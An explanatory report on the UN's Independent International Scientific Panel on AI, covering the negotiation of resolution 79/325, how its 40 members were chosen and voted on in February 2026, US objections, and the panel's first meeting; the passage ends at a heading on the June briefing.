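# The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: Its First Meeting and First Months of Work

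## Why the UN created a scientific panel on AI, and the rules it set

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed to assess the evidence on AI for all governments. It first met on 3 March 2026, by video. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the members elected two co-chairs at that meeting: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel writes reports but has no power to regulate AI, and governments do not have to act on its findings.

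Diplomats call such a body a science-policy panel, meaning a group of experts who summarize research for governments so that negotiators can debate what to do without first having to argue about the facts. The best-known one is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Much of the disagreement over the AI panel's design was about how closely to copy the IPCC, especially in how much say governments should have.

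### From an advisory body to a resolution

The idea for the panel came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 for twelve months. The UN chose the body's 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from 33 countries and from government, business and civil society. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's report, made a scientific panel its first recommendation.

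The members had two complaints. The first was about which countries take part in international initiatives on AI. They looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none.

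The other complaint was about unequal knowledge of AI. The field produces more claims than an ordinary ministry can sort through, and much of the basic research had moved into private companies, partly because computing power is so expensive. The Advisory Body reported concerns that financial interests would steer that research, and it wanted to correct the imbalance between those companies and everyone else. It thought pooling the scientific work globally would be more efficient than scattered, overlapping efforts.

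Both complaints stem from the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to computing power, data, skills and AI systems. Countries with few AI researchers have the most to gain from a panel that reads the research for them. This helps explain why developing countries fought so hard over the panel's design, even though it only writes reports.

The Advisory Body proposed that the panel start with 30 to 50 unpaid members, some nominated by states and others self-nominated. They would publish a yearly report, a quarterly digest on ways AI could support the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030), and extra reports when new risks appeared. A steering committee would draw up the research agenda. The Advisory Body listed the IPCC as one precedent but warned that no existing panel was perfectly suited to AI and that the UN should not replicate one directly.

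Governments took up the idea within days. On 22 September 2024 they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the UN's Pact for the Future. *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, reproduces the passage in which governments promised a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups. They left nearly everything else open and asked the president of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators to work out the terms. The president appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain.

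Their talks with member states began on 17 January 2025. The timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a paper of "elements" in February, a first, or "zero", draft in March, and four revisions between May and July. The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

The General Assembly and the Secretary-General have separate jobs under the resolution. The Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created the panel, wrote its rules, appoints its members and can question its co-chairs. The Secretary-General runs the search for candidates, recommends a list and provides staff support. According to the UN, the panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

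### The rules in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) is four pages long, and the rules for the panel take up just over one page.

The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, meaning that they speak as individuals and not for a government, company or university, even one that pays their salary. The first term runs from 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members by recorded vote, to 11 February 2029, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

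To find the members, the Secretary-General had to publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 names. The criteria are outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by region and gender, with "due consideration" for people whom governments nominate. UN employees cannot serve, but employees of AI companies can. No more than two members may share a nationality, and no more than two may share an affiliation, such as a company or a university. The nationality limit means that the 40 members must come from at least 20 countries, and that the United States and China, which dominate advanced AI development, can hold at most four seats between them.

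The panel's main duty is to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The members should give governments evidence that bears on a policy choice without telling them which choice to make. For example, they could report that a common safety test misses certain dangerous abilities, but not that governments should ban every model that fails a better test. The distinction isn't sharp, because giving one risk ten pages and another a paragraph already signals to ministers which one to worry about. The members work from existing research and do not run experiments. They may also publish thematic briefs, which are short assessments of one issue, whenever they think a subject needs one.

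The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs, taking region and gender into account. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views. One such briefing took place on 19 June 2026, according to a UN transcript.

The yearly report goes to the Global Dialogue, which the same resolution created. The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments hold a high-level session, and companies, academics and civil society groups join the plenary. The panel also presents its findings. The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and set the first full session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, alongside AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's yearly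 summit. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and does not regulate. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that it produces a summary by its co-chairs and material for other UN processes.

Applicants to the panel must disclose all conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep disclosing them while they serve. But the Assembly did not name anyone to judge the disclosures, say which conflicts should disqualify someone, or require the disclosures to be published.

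The panel covers only the non-military uses of AI. Negotiators tightened this limit during the talks. In the second revision of the draft resolution, "non-military" described only the scope of the Global Digital Compact, but by the fourth it applied to the panel's own activities. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from a digital rights group, warned that the limit could leave out many "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The concern is reasonable, because a model that can find flaws in software is useful to both a hospital's security team and an army, and the resolution has no test for deciding when research on such a model becomes military.

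Funding is the weakest part of the design. The Secretary-General must support the panel "within existing resources and mandates", which means no new budget. States, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, for instance to cover travel for participants from developing countries, and the UN must disclose these contributions. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, pointed out that the UN's small Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is central to supporting the panel, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding at a time when the UN was cutting staff. Panel members are unpaid. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that this could make it hard to recruit experts in the Global South whose institutions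 are already short of resources.

The panel's future is also unsettled. The Assembly "may" decide whether to continue its terms at the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, when the first members will have served less than two of their three years. The UN calls the panel a "standing" mechanism, and it is one compared with the one-year Advisory Body.

### What developing countries wanted from the IPCC model

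The IPCC is formally a body of governments. Their representatives meet in a plenary that sets the procedures, agrees the outline of each report and elects a bureau to oversee the work. Scientists write the chapters and revise them after comments from other experts and from governments. The plenary then approves the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The scientists who wrote the report take part in that session and defend the text against changes that the evidence does not support. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the counterpart for nature, also has a government plenary that approves its summaries.

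This process takes six to seven years per cycle at the IPCC and three at IPBES, according to Tony Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In return, governments get a text they accept as their own. A state that has approved a sentence about rising seas will find it awkward to dismiss it as propaganda at the next climate conference.

Oweke negotiated the panel's terms for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries that bargains together at the UN. He is now a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He says the contentious point was the panel's independence from governments. The developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and for a larger role in nominating the experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to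 influence the panel.

In its own statements from early 2025, the Group described something much stronger than a tenuous link. On 19 February, in the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), the G77 asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", with government representatives in a plenary and a bureau elected by member states. On 14 March it repeated the demand and "strongly" rejected the idea of a selection committee to oversee the choice of experts. The scientists in the working groups would have been independent, as they are at the IPCC, but governments would have overseen them. Oweke may have in mind the more modest position that the Group reached later. The panel was ultimately created without a plenary.

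The Group spoke of balancing "political legitimacy and scientific credibility", and a government that had no part in framing a report's questions may see little reason to use the answers. Elected seats would also have guaranteed developing countries a place in a field where most of the money and the best-known researchers are elsewhere. The counterargument is that a government with a vote on the experts or the text can use it to suppress a finding it dislikes. When the resolution was adopted, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the UN record of the meeting.

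Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), a group at Oxford, suggested a middle way in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. A council of 40 elected states would sit above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it, and a state that disagreed could add a footnote. The IPCC works by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence. Under the Oxford rule, that government would have needed 26 others to change one. But the whole report would also have needed two-thirds approval, so 14 of the 40 states could have blocked it together.

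### How the drafts changed

The co-facilitators tried several ways of giving governments a role before dropping most of them. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) included the selection committee that the Group of 77 disliked. The zero draft of 19 March replaced it with two bodies: an expert committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General, and an advisory committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly with seats split equally among the UN's regional groups. The experts would run the work and the advisers would contribute to it. In its comments on this draft, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), a business lobby, welcomed the small expert committee, asked for scientists from the private sector on the panel, and wanted a clear statement that the panel would do no new research. The Group of 77 had asked for the panel to have the power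 to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, but the final text is closer to the ICC's position.

The first revision, of 15 May, moved furthest towards the developing countries' position. It proposed a "Plenary on AI", according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project that tracked the talks. This new body under the General Assembly would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. A separate committee of 20 would appoint the panel's 40 experts. The Plenary would elect ten committee members from states' nominees, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten.

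Three weeks later, on 4 June, the second revision removed both the Plenary and the committee. Under the new text, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and give the Assembly a "closed list" of 40 names to appoint, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The revision also added the word "non-prescriptive".

Hardly anybody liked the draft. The Group of 77 said it could not support it. Global Partners Digital called it a "clear regression" for the opposite reason, that it gave states too much power over appointments and other groups too little. This complaint seems overstated, since states kept only the right to nominate candidates and to vote on a list someone else had drawn up. But Global Partners Digital was right that the draft no longer had an independent body between the Secretary-General's office and the final list, and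 the resolution doesn't have one either.

From then on, the structure did not change and negotiators worked on the details. The table compares the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* with the third and fourth revisions and the resolution.

| Rule | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
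| Disclosure of interests | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Limit on members with the same background | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | No rule | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration, along with other nominations | Due consideration, along with other nominations | No mention | Due consideration; no mention of other nominations |
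| Updates to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Working groups | No mention | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Voluntary contributions | Allowed | Allowed, and public | Allowed, and public | Allowed, and public |
| Joint text on AI governance before the 2027 review | None; a chapter within the review | A resolution | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
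| The panel's future in 2027 | Assembly "shall" review it | Assembly "may" decide on it | Assembly "may" decide on it | Assembly "may" decide on it |

The zero draft, as the ICC quotes it, required all candidates to disclose their interests in full. The second revision only encouraged them to, so a candidate could have kept quiet about a consulting contract without breaking any rule. A donor could also have paid for the panel's work without the public knowing. The third revision restored the duty to disclose interests and required voluntary contributions to be public.

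The rules for choosing members changed until the end of the negotiations. The fourth revision allowed no more than two people from the same employer but set no limit by country, so a country with many universities and companies could have filled a dozen seats. The final text limits both. It also restored the reference to government nominations, which the fourth revision had dropped, but without the words "and other nominations" that had accompanied it earlier. This was a small gain for the states that wanted more control, and about the only one they made on appointments after May.

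They lost ground on the Dialogue. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identified the negotiated declaration on AI governance as the main substantive change in July. By August, consultations had replaced the negotiations, and common understandings had replaced the declaration. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must now try to find those understandings.

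The Group of 77 still joined the consensus. In its statement that day, it said nobody should mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its priorities. It listed these as help for developing countries in building AI skills and capacity, a meaningful part in nominations, and continuity "under a strong intergovernmental framework". Iran said more bluntly that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger*.

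### Where the panel departs from the IPCC

Oweke finds three departures from the climate and biodiversity panels, in speed, in independence and in the making of rules.

The AI panel must report every year, because a report that took six years would describe systems that are no longer in use. The long cycles at the IPCC and IPBES allow extensive review of drafts, but a yearly cycle leaves much less time for it. Oweke adds that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. The panel also has less settled science to summarise than climate scientists do. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* summarises a session in which Bengio discussed how hard it is to reach scientific consensus on the risks and benefits of AI.

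The panel is also meant to be independent of governments, companies and the UN itself. Governments quarrelled over independence from governments, but widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies. They were also wary of the UN. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and lobby governments for texts that favour them. Member states therefore wanted the UN to supply logistics, not advice, and were unwilling to let the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat. The zero draft had named that office and two UN agencies; the final text refers only to "system-wide capacities", including a working group that brings the agencies together. According to the UN, the head of that office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, which has staff from other agencies and does not direct the scientific work.

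The last difference may matter most. At the IPCC and IPBES, the government plenary decides how the experts handle conflicts of interest, prepare and approve reports, and make decisions. Resolution 79/325 contains almost no rules on these points. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text out of "political expediency". The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore both write and apply the rules. According to the UN record, when the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures.

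Because the rules were vague, forty people who had mostly never worked with the UN had to invent a procedure while producing a report within months. Critics of the report can always say that the panel wrote its own rules. But no government can delay the report by objecting to a paragraph. The UN gave up the IPCC's way of binding governments to the findings in exchange for speed and independence, which is reasonable if the reports are good enough to persuade governments that never approved them.

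The UN elements paper included horizon scanning and early warning of fast-moving technologies among the panel's functions. The resolution omits these functions, although the UN still describes the panel as "an early-warning system and evidence engine". Members can choose to take them on through thematic briefs.

### The International AI Safety Report

When the UN created its panel, there was already an international scientific report on AI, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The British government commissioned it after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended that a UN panel build on the interim version.

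The safety report covers what general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, are capable of, what risks they bring and how developers can reduce those risks. One such risk is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts by itself. The UN panel has a broader mandate, which covers the opportunities and social impacts of any kind of civilian AI as well as the risks. For example, a study of crop-disease software on small farms is clearly within the panel's remit but at best on the edge of the safety report's.

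The safety report has a narrower subject than the UN panel, a head start of more than two years and a large body of reviewed text. The two also differ in the role they give governments. Bengio leads the safety report's writers, and an advisory panel comments on their drafts. About 30 countries and a few international organisations, including the UN, nominate experts to that advisory panel. Other governments have no seat on it, but they could vote on the UN panel's members and can question its co-chairs in the General Assembly.

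## How the 40 members were chosen, and the vote of February 2026

Guterres opened the search for members on 25 September 2025, the day the UN launched the Global Dialogue, and gave candidates until 31 October to apply. They had to fill in an online form and email a CV in English of no more than three pages. The position was unpaid. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* sought people who build AI systems or study their safety, people who apply AI in fields such as health and agriculture, and people who study its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

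More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. Governments could nominate candidates, but people could also apply without a government's support. The UN's FAQ doesn't give the number of the 40 members who had that support. The number would be useful because a member who owes the seat partly to a ministry may find it harder to sign a finding that the ministry dislikes.

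Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres called this an "independent review". The reviewers did not answer to any one government or company, but "independent" is a generous description because all three bodies belong to the UN and now help staff the panel's secretariat. Negotiators had dropped the idea of a separate selection committee in June 2025.

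Guterres announced his 40 nominees at a press conference in New York on 4 February 2026. He said the panel would help the world separate "fact from fakes, and science from slop", as quoted by IISD (2026), a think tank on sustainable development. He also wanted a body "that doesn't serve the interests of any country", according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers with four members on the list. Governments had eight days to study the names before the Assembly met, and they could only accept or reject the list as a whole.

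### Who the members are

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The table sorts them by nationality into the UN's five regional groups, using the official biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. It counts the United States and Türkiye with the Western group, as the UN does in elections.

| Regional group | UN member states | Panel members | States per panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 6.8 |
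| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 1.9 |

The Western group, which also includes Canada, Australia and Israel, has 15% of the UN's member states and 38% of the seats. Citizens of countries in the Group of 77 and China hold 19 seats, just under half, although the bloc makes up more than two-thirds of the UN. Representation is far from equal, but it is much broader than in the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body had examined, in which most countries had no part. A list based on research records alone would probably have included more people from North America, Europe and China.

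The 40 members come from 37 countries, because China, Germany and the United States have two each. The Chinese members are Haitao Song and Jian Wang, the Germans are Maximilian Nickel and Bernhard Schölkopf, and the Americans are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. When Maria Ressa and Bengio briefed the Assembly on 19 June, Ressa spoke of "40 people from 33 countries", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). That is wrong as a count of nationalities. The transcription software may have misheard her, or she may have been thinking of the earlier Advisory Body, whose members did come from 33 countries.

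Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Only two members are American, but eight hold or have held posts at American universities. Hoda Heidari, the member from Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Alvitta Ottley, from Saint Kitts and Nevis, teaches in St. Louis. Four of the eight African members have university posts in Europe or North America. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two people on the panel, the most the resolution allows for one institution.

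Ressa told the Assembly that many members are "hybrid" like her, living in one country and moving between others. That can be an advantage, since someone who grew up in Dakar and runs a laboratory in New Jersey knows both places. But a researcher in Pittsburgh doesn't face the power cuts and scarce computing time that colleagues do in poorer countries, which the panel is partly meant to serve. According to UN Transcripts, Indonesia warned that research evidence from developing countries is limited and asked the panel to involve more researchers who work there.

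Two of the African members who work in Africa are Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads the AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, and Vukosi Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for African languages. Nabende said she wanted to bring the panel "scientific evidence from the Global South", according to AI4D, a research network they both belong to.

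Leslie Teo of Singapore has a similar interest in languages. He leads the development of SEA-LION, an open-source language model for Southeast Asia, and used to be chief economist of GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese online retailer, and now directs a research laboratory in Zhejiang. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan trained as a doctor and is chief AI officer at PATH, a global health charity. Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a Turkish physicist, uses AI models to analyse radiation in space.

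A few members study social and ethical questions more than technical ones. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics is an expert on children's rights online. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote a textbook on AI ethics. The technical members include Lior Rokach, an Israeli specialist in machine learning for cybersecurity and health, and Adji Bousso Dieng, a Senegalese scientist at Princeton who works on AI for the natural sciences.

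Most of the others are computer scientists. Ressa described the panel to the Assembly as a mix of "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists", but most of those professions have only one or two members on the panel. For example, Teo is the only member whose official biography mentions work as an economist, although the panel has to assess how AI affects jobs and growth. The members can fill such gaps by consulting outside experts.

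About three-quarters of the members' official biographies mention a professorship or another university post. The other members come from companies, charities and public research bodies. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce each employ one member, and critics later faulted the panel for this.

### The vote of 12 February

The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, as it did at the start of the same meeting when it appointed a Mexican and an American to a UN inspection body. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

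In the General Assembly, 117 countries voted for the list of members. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday (2026). No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the American vote could not stop the appointments.

The other 72 member states did not vote. The Group of 77 and China has 134 members, and most of Europe voted in favour, so dozens of developing countries did not vote for a list their bloc supported. Countries often miss UN votes only because their missions are small and had nobody in the room. Even so, the result is stronger evidence that the United States was isolated than that other countries cared much about the panel.

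### The American case against the panel

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission to the UN, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

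This objection to the panel itself is weak, because the members summarise research and the resolution bars them from prescribing policy. If that exceeds the UN's mandate, so does the work of the IPCC. The objection has more force against what might come later. The co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must look for "common understandings" on AI governance, and governments that already agree on the evidence will find it easier to agree on rules, which the panel's supporters want and the Trump administration does not.

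Lovelace also said that the United States would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel's 40 members include two Chinese citizens, one Russian and one Iranian. They serve as individuals, and the panel's text does not need any government's approval. An authoritarian government could still pressure a member who lives and works under its rule, and serving in a personal capacity is little protection against that, but four members cannot get a finding adopted by themselves.

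Her best point was the administration's concern about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, as quoted by Newsday. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the three reviewing bodies. But neither Guterres's statement nor the UN's FAQ explains how the reviewers ranked 2,600 people, how long their shortlist was or who made the final cuts. A rejected applicant with a strong record has no way to tell whether the reason was merit, nationality or politics.

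### How other governments answered

Speaking for the Group of 77 and China before the vote, Uruguay's representative backed the list and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". The G77 had always asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based selection. In its statement, the group credited Guterres with trying to ensure broad geographical representation but did not call the process transparent.

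The Group, the largest bloc in the room, also asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" to include developing countries in decisions about AI, along with affordable finance and technology transfer. The United States had objected that a scientific panel would lead to global governance, and the Group replied that it wanted such governance.

After the vote, Spain's representative made a similar case on behalf of both co-facilitators, Spain and Costa Rica. He argued that AI ties countries together so closely that it needs "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", and he quoted his prime minister: "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." This was the closest anyone came to answering the American point about sovereignty. If an AI system built in one country can cause harm in another, national rules are not enough to protect the second country. The argument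 supports some form of cooperation, though not necessarily through the UN.

Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. It called on the members to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it described as essential to the panel's legitimacy. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on it as a whole.

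China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". At the UN, capacity-building covers training, equipment and other help that lets poorer countries develop and use a technology themselves. The panel has no money to provide such help. But in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments stressed that the panel's work would contribute to "informing and improving" capacity-building efforts, and encouraged UN agencies to take its findings into account.

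China repeated the request at the June briefing and warned against an "AI Iron curtain". It also asked for practical recommendations, although Bengio had told the meeting that the panel does not make any. China sells AI systems abroad and competes with the United States for influence in developing countries, so a report centred on access to technology would be more useful to it than one on the dangers of advanced models. Many developing countries asked for the same emphasis in June for their own reasons.

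### Ukraine's objection to the Russian member

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative had "serious reservations" about him, saying that his close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

Neznamov's official biography confirms much of this. He is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. His title suggests that he runs one area of the bank's work, not the whole bank.

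Neznamov must disclose these ties, but the resolution does not settle whether they disqualify him. A ban on people with links to a state would also have excluded Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu, a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Ukraine's real objection was to the particular state Neznamov has ties to, which a conflict-of-interest rule is poorly suited to address. Because the Assembly was voting on all 40 names at once, Ukraine could object to him only by withholding its support from the other 39 as well.

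### Why the United States had let the resolution pass

In August 2025 the Assembly had adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which at the UN means only that no country asked for one. A government that disliked the text could have stayed quiet. Spain's government welcomed the adoption as a sign of "broad support from the international community" in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025).

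The United States did so that day. Fear of standing alone was not the reason, since at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The UN account of the meeting mentions no American statement on the AI panel.

The administration had also already taken a position on international AI bodies in its AI Action Plan, published the month before. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), the administration supported cooperation among "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations or come under the influence of Chinese companies. Lovelace used almost the same words about like-minded nations in February.

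US policy was the same in August and in February, but by February the United States had decided to act on it at the UN. The first sign of this change came on 24 September 2025, a day before the launch of the Dialogue, when the United States voiced its opposition in a Security Council debate, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

The reasons for the change can only be inferred. By August, negotiators had removed the parts of the resolution that Washington would have disliked most, such as a new body of governments and a negotiated declaration. The panel that remained had no members, budget or power. By February there were 40 names, some from China, Russia and Iran, and a report was due within five months. The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the membership was part of the reason. A vote on the names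 also gave the United States a second chance to put its opposition on the record with almost no consequences.

### American policy since the vote

Eight days later, the administration repeated this message at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from benefiting from AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he also recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris a year earlier to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity.

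The tone was a little softer by the summer. On 1 June Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, deepfakes and threats to physical infrastructure. He said the administration had not yet decided how to do this, according to Nextgov. A scientific panel could be useful on these subjects, though Helberg was talking about cooperation between governments, not the UN.

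More than 30 delegations spoke when Ressa and Bengio briefed the Assembly on 19 June, but the United States did not. Although it had called the Global Dialogue an overreach in February, it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Dialogue in Geneva in July, where the panel presented its first report. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes the US participation as "at the working level". Luxembourg, by contrast, had promised to send its prime minister.

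Meanwhile, the administration has focused on groups it leads. The main one is Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips and the minerals that go into them. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. China is building a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July, as Tanner and colleagues report.

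Other governments have worked with both Washington and the UN. The partners that joined Pax Silica in June included Costa Rica, which had helped negotiate the panel's creation, and El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Global Dialogue.

The United States could harm the panel more by cutting UN funding than by voting against it, because the panel has no budget of its own. Trump has ordered officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding for others, according to Nextgov. Cuts to UN funding would leave fewer staff available for the panel's secretariat, even if the cuts weren't aimed at the panel.

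## What the panel decided at its first meeting, and how it organised its work

The panel first met on 3 March 2026, nineteen days after the General Assembly appointed its members. They joined by video, and Guterres spoke to them from New York. His envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, took part, as did ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin and UNESCO head Khaled el-Enany. Guterres also expected the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to attend. They needed the panel's first report for their meeting in July.

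The UN has reported only one decision from that day, the election of two co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members that within a few months they would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment. The panel therefore still had no procedures four months before it had to present a report to governments.

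### The co-chairs and the missing vice-chairs

Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines meet the UN General Assembly's rule on developed and developing countries and its request for gender balance. The UN's account of the election doesn't include a vote count or mention any other candidates.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which gave him more experience with this kind of work than anyone else on the panel.

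Ressa co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news site, and has experienced some of the harms the panel studies. She told the General Assembly in June that she used to get an average of 90 hate messages an hour and that her government had tried to jail her, according to UN Transcripts.

The resolution also allowed the members to elect up to three vice-chairs, but they appear not to have elected any. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, gives titles only to Bengio and Ressa in its member list. The UN's FAQ doesn't mention vice-chairs, and neither did Bengio when he described the panel's organisation to the Assembly.

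An earlier draft would have made it harder to leave the posts empty. According to CADE, the first revision called for two co-chairs and three vice-chairs from the five regional groups, which probably meant one officer for each region. Africa, Eastern Europe and Latin America have nobody in the leadership. But Bengio says the members settled the main rules together, although Oweke had expected the leadership to do so. If so, the empty posts matter less than they would in a body whose leaders make the decisions.

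### The briefing of 19 June

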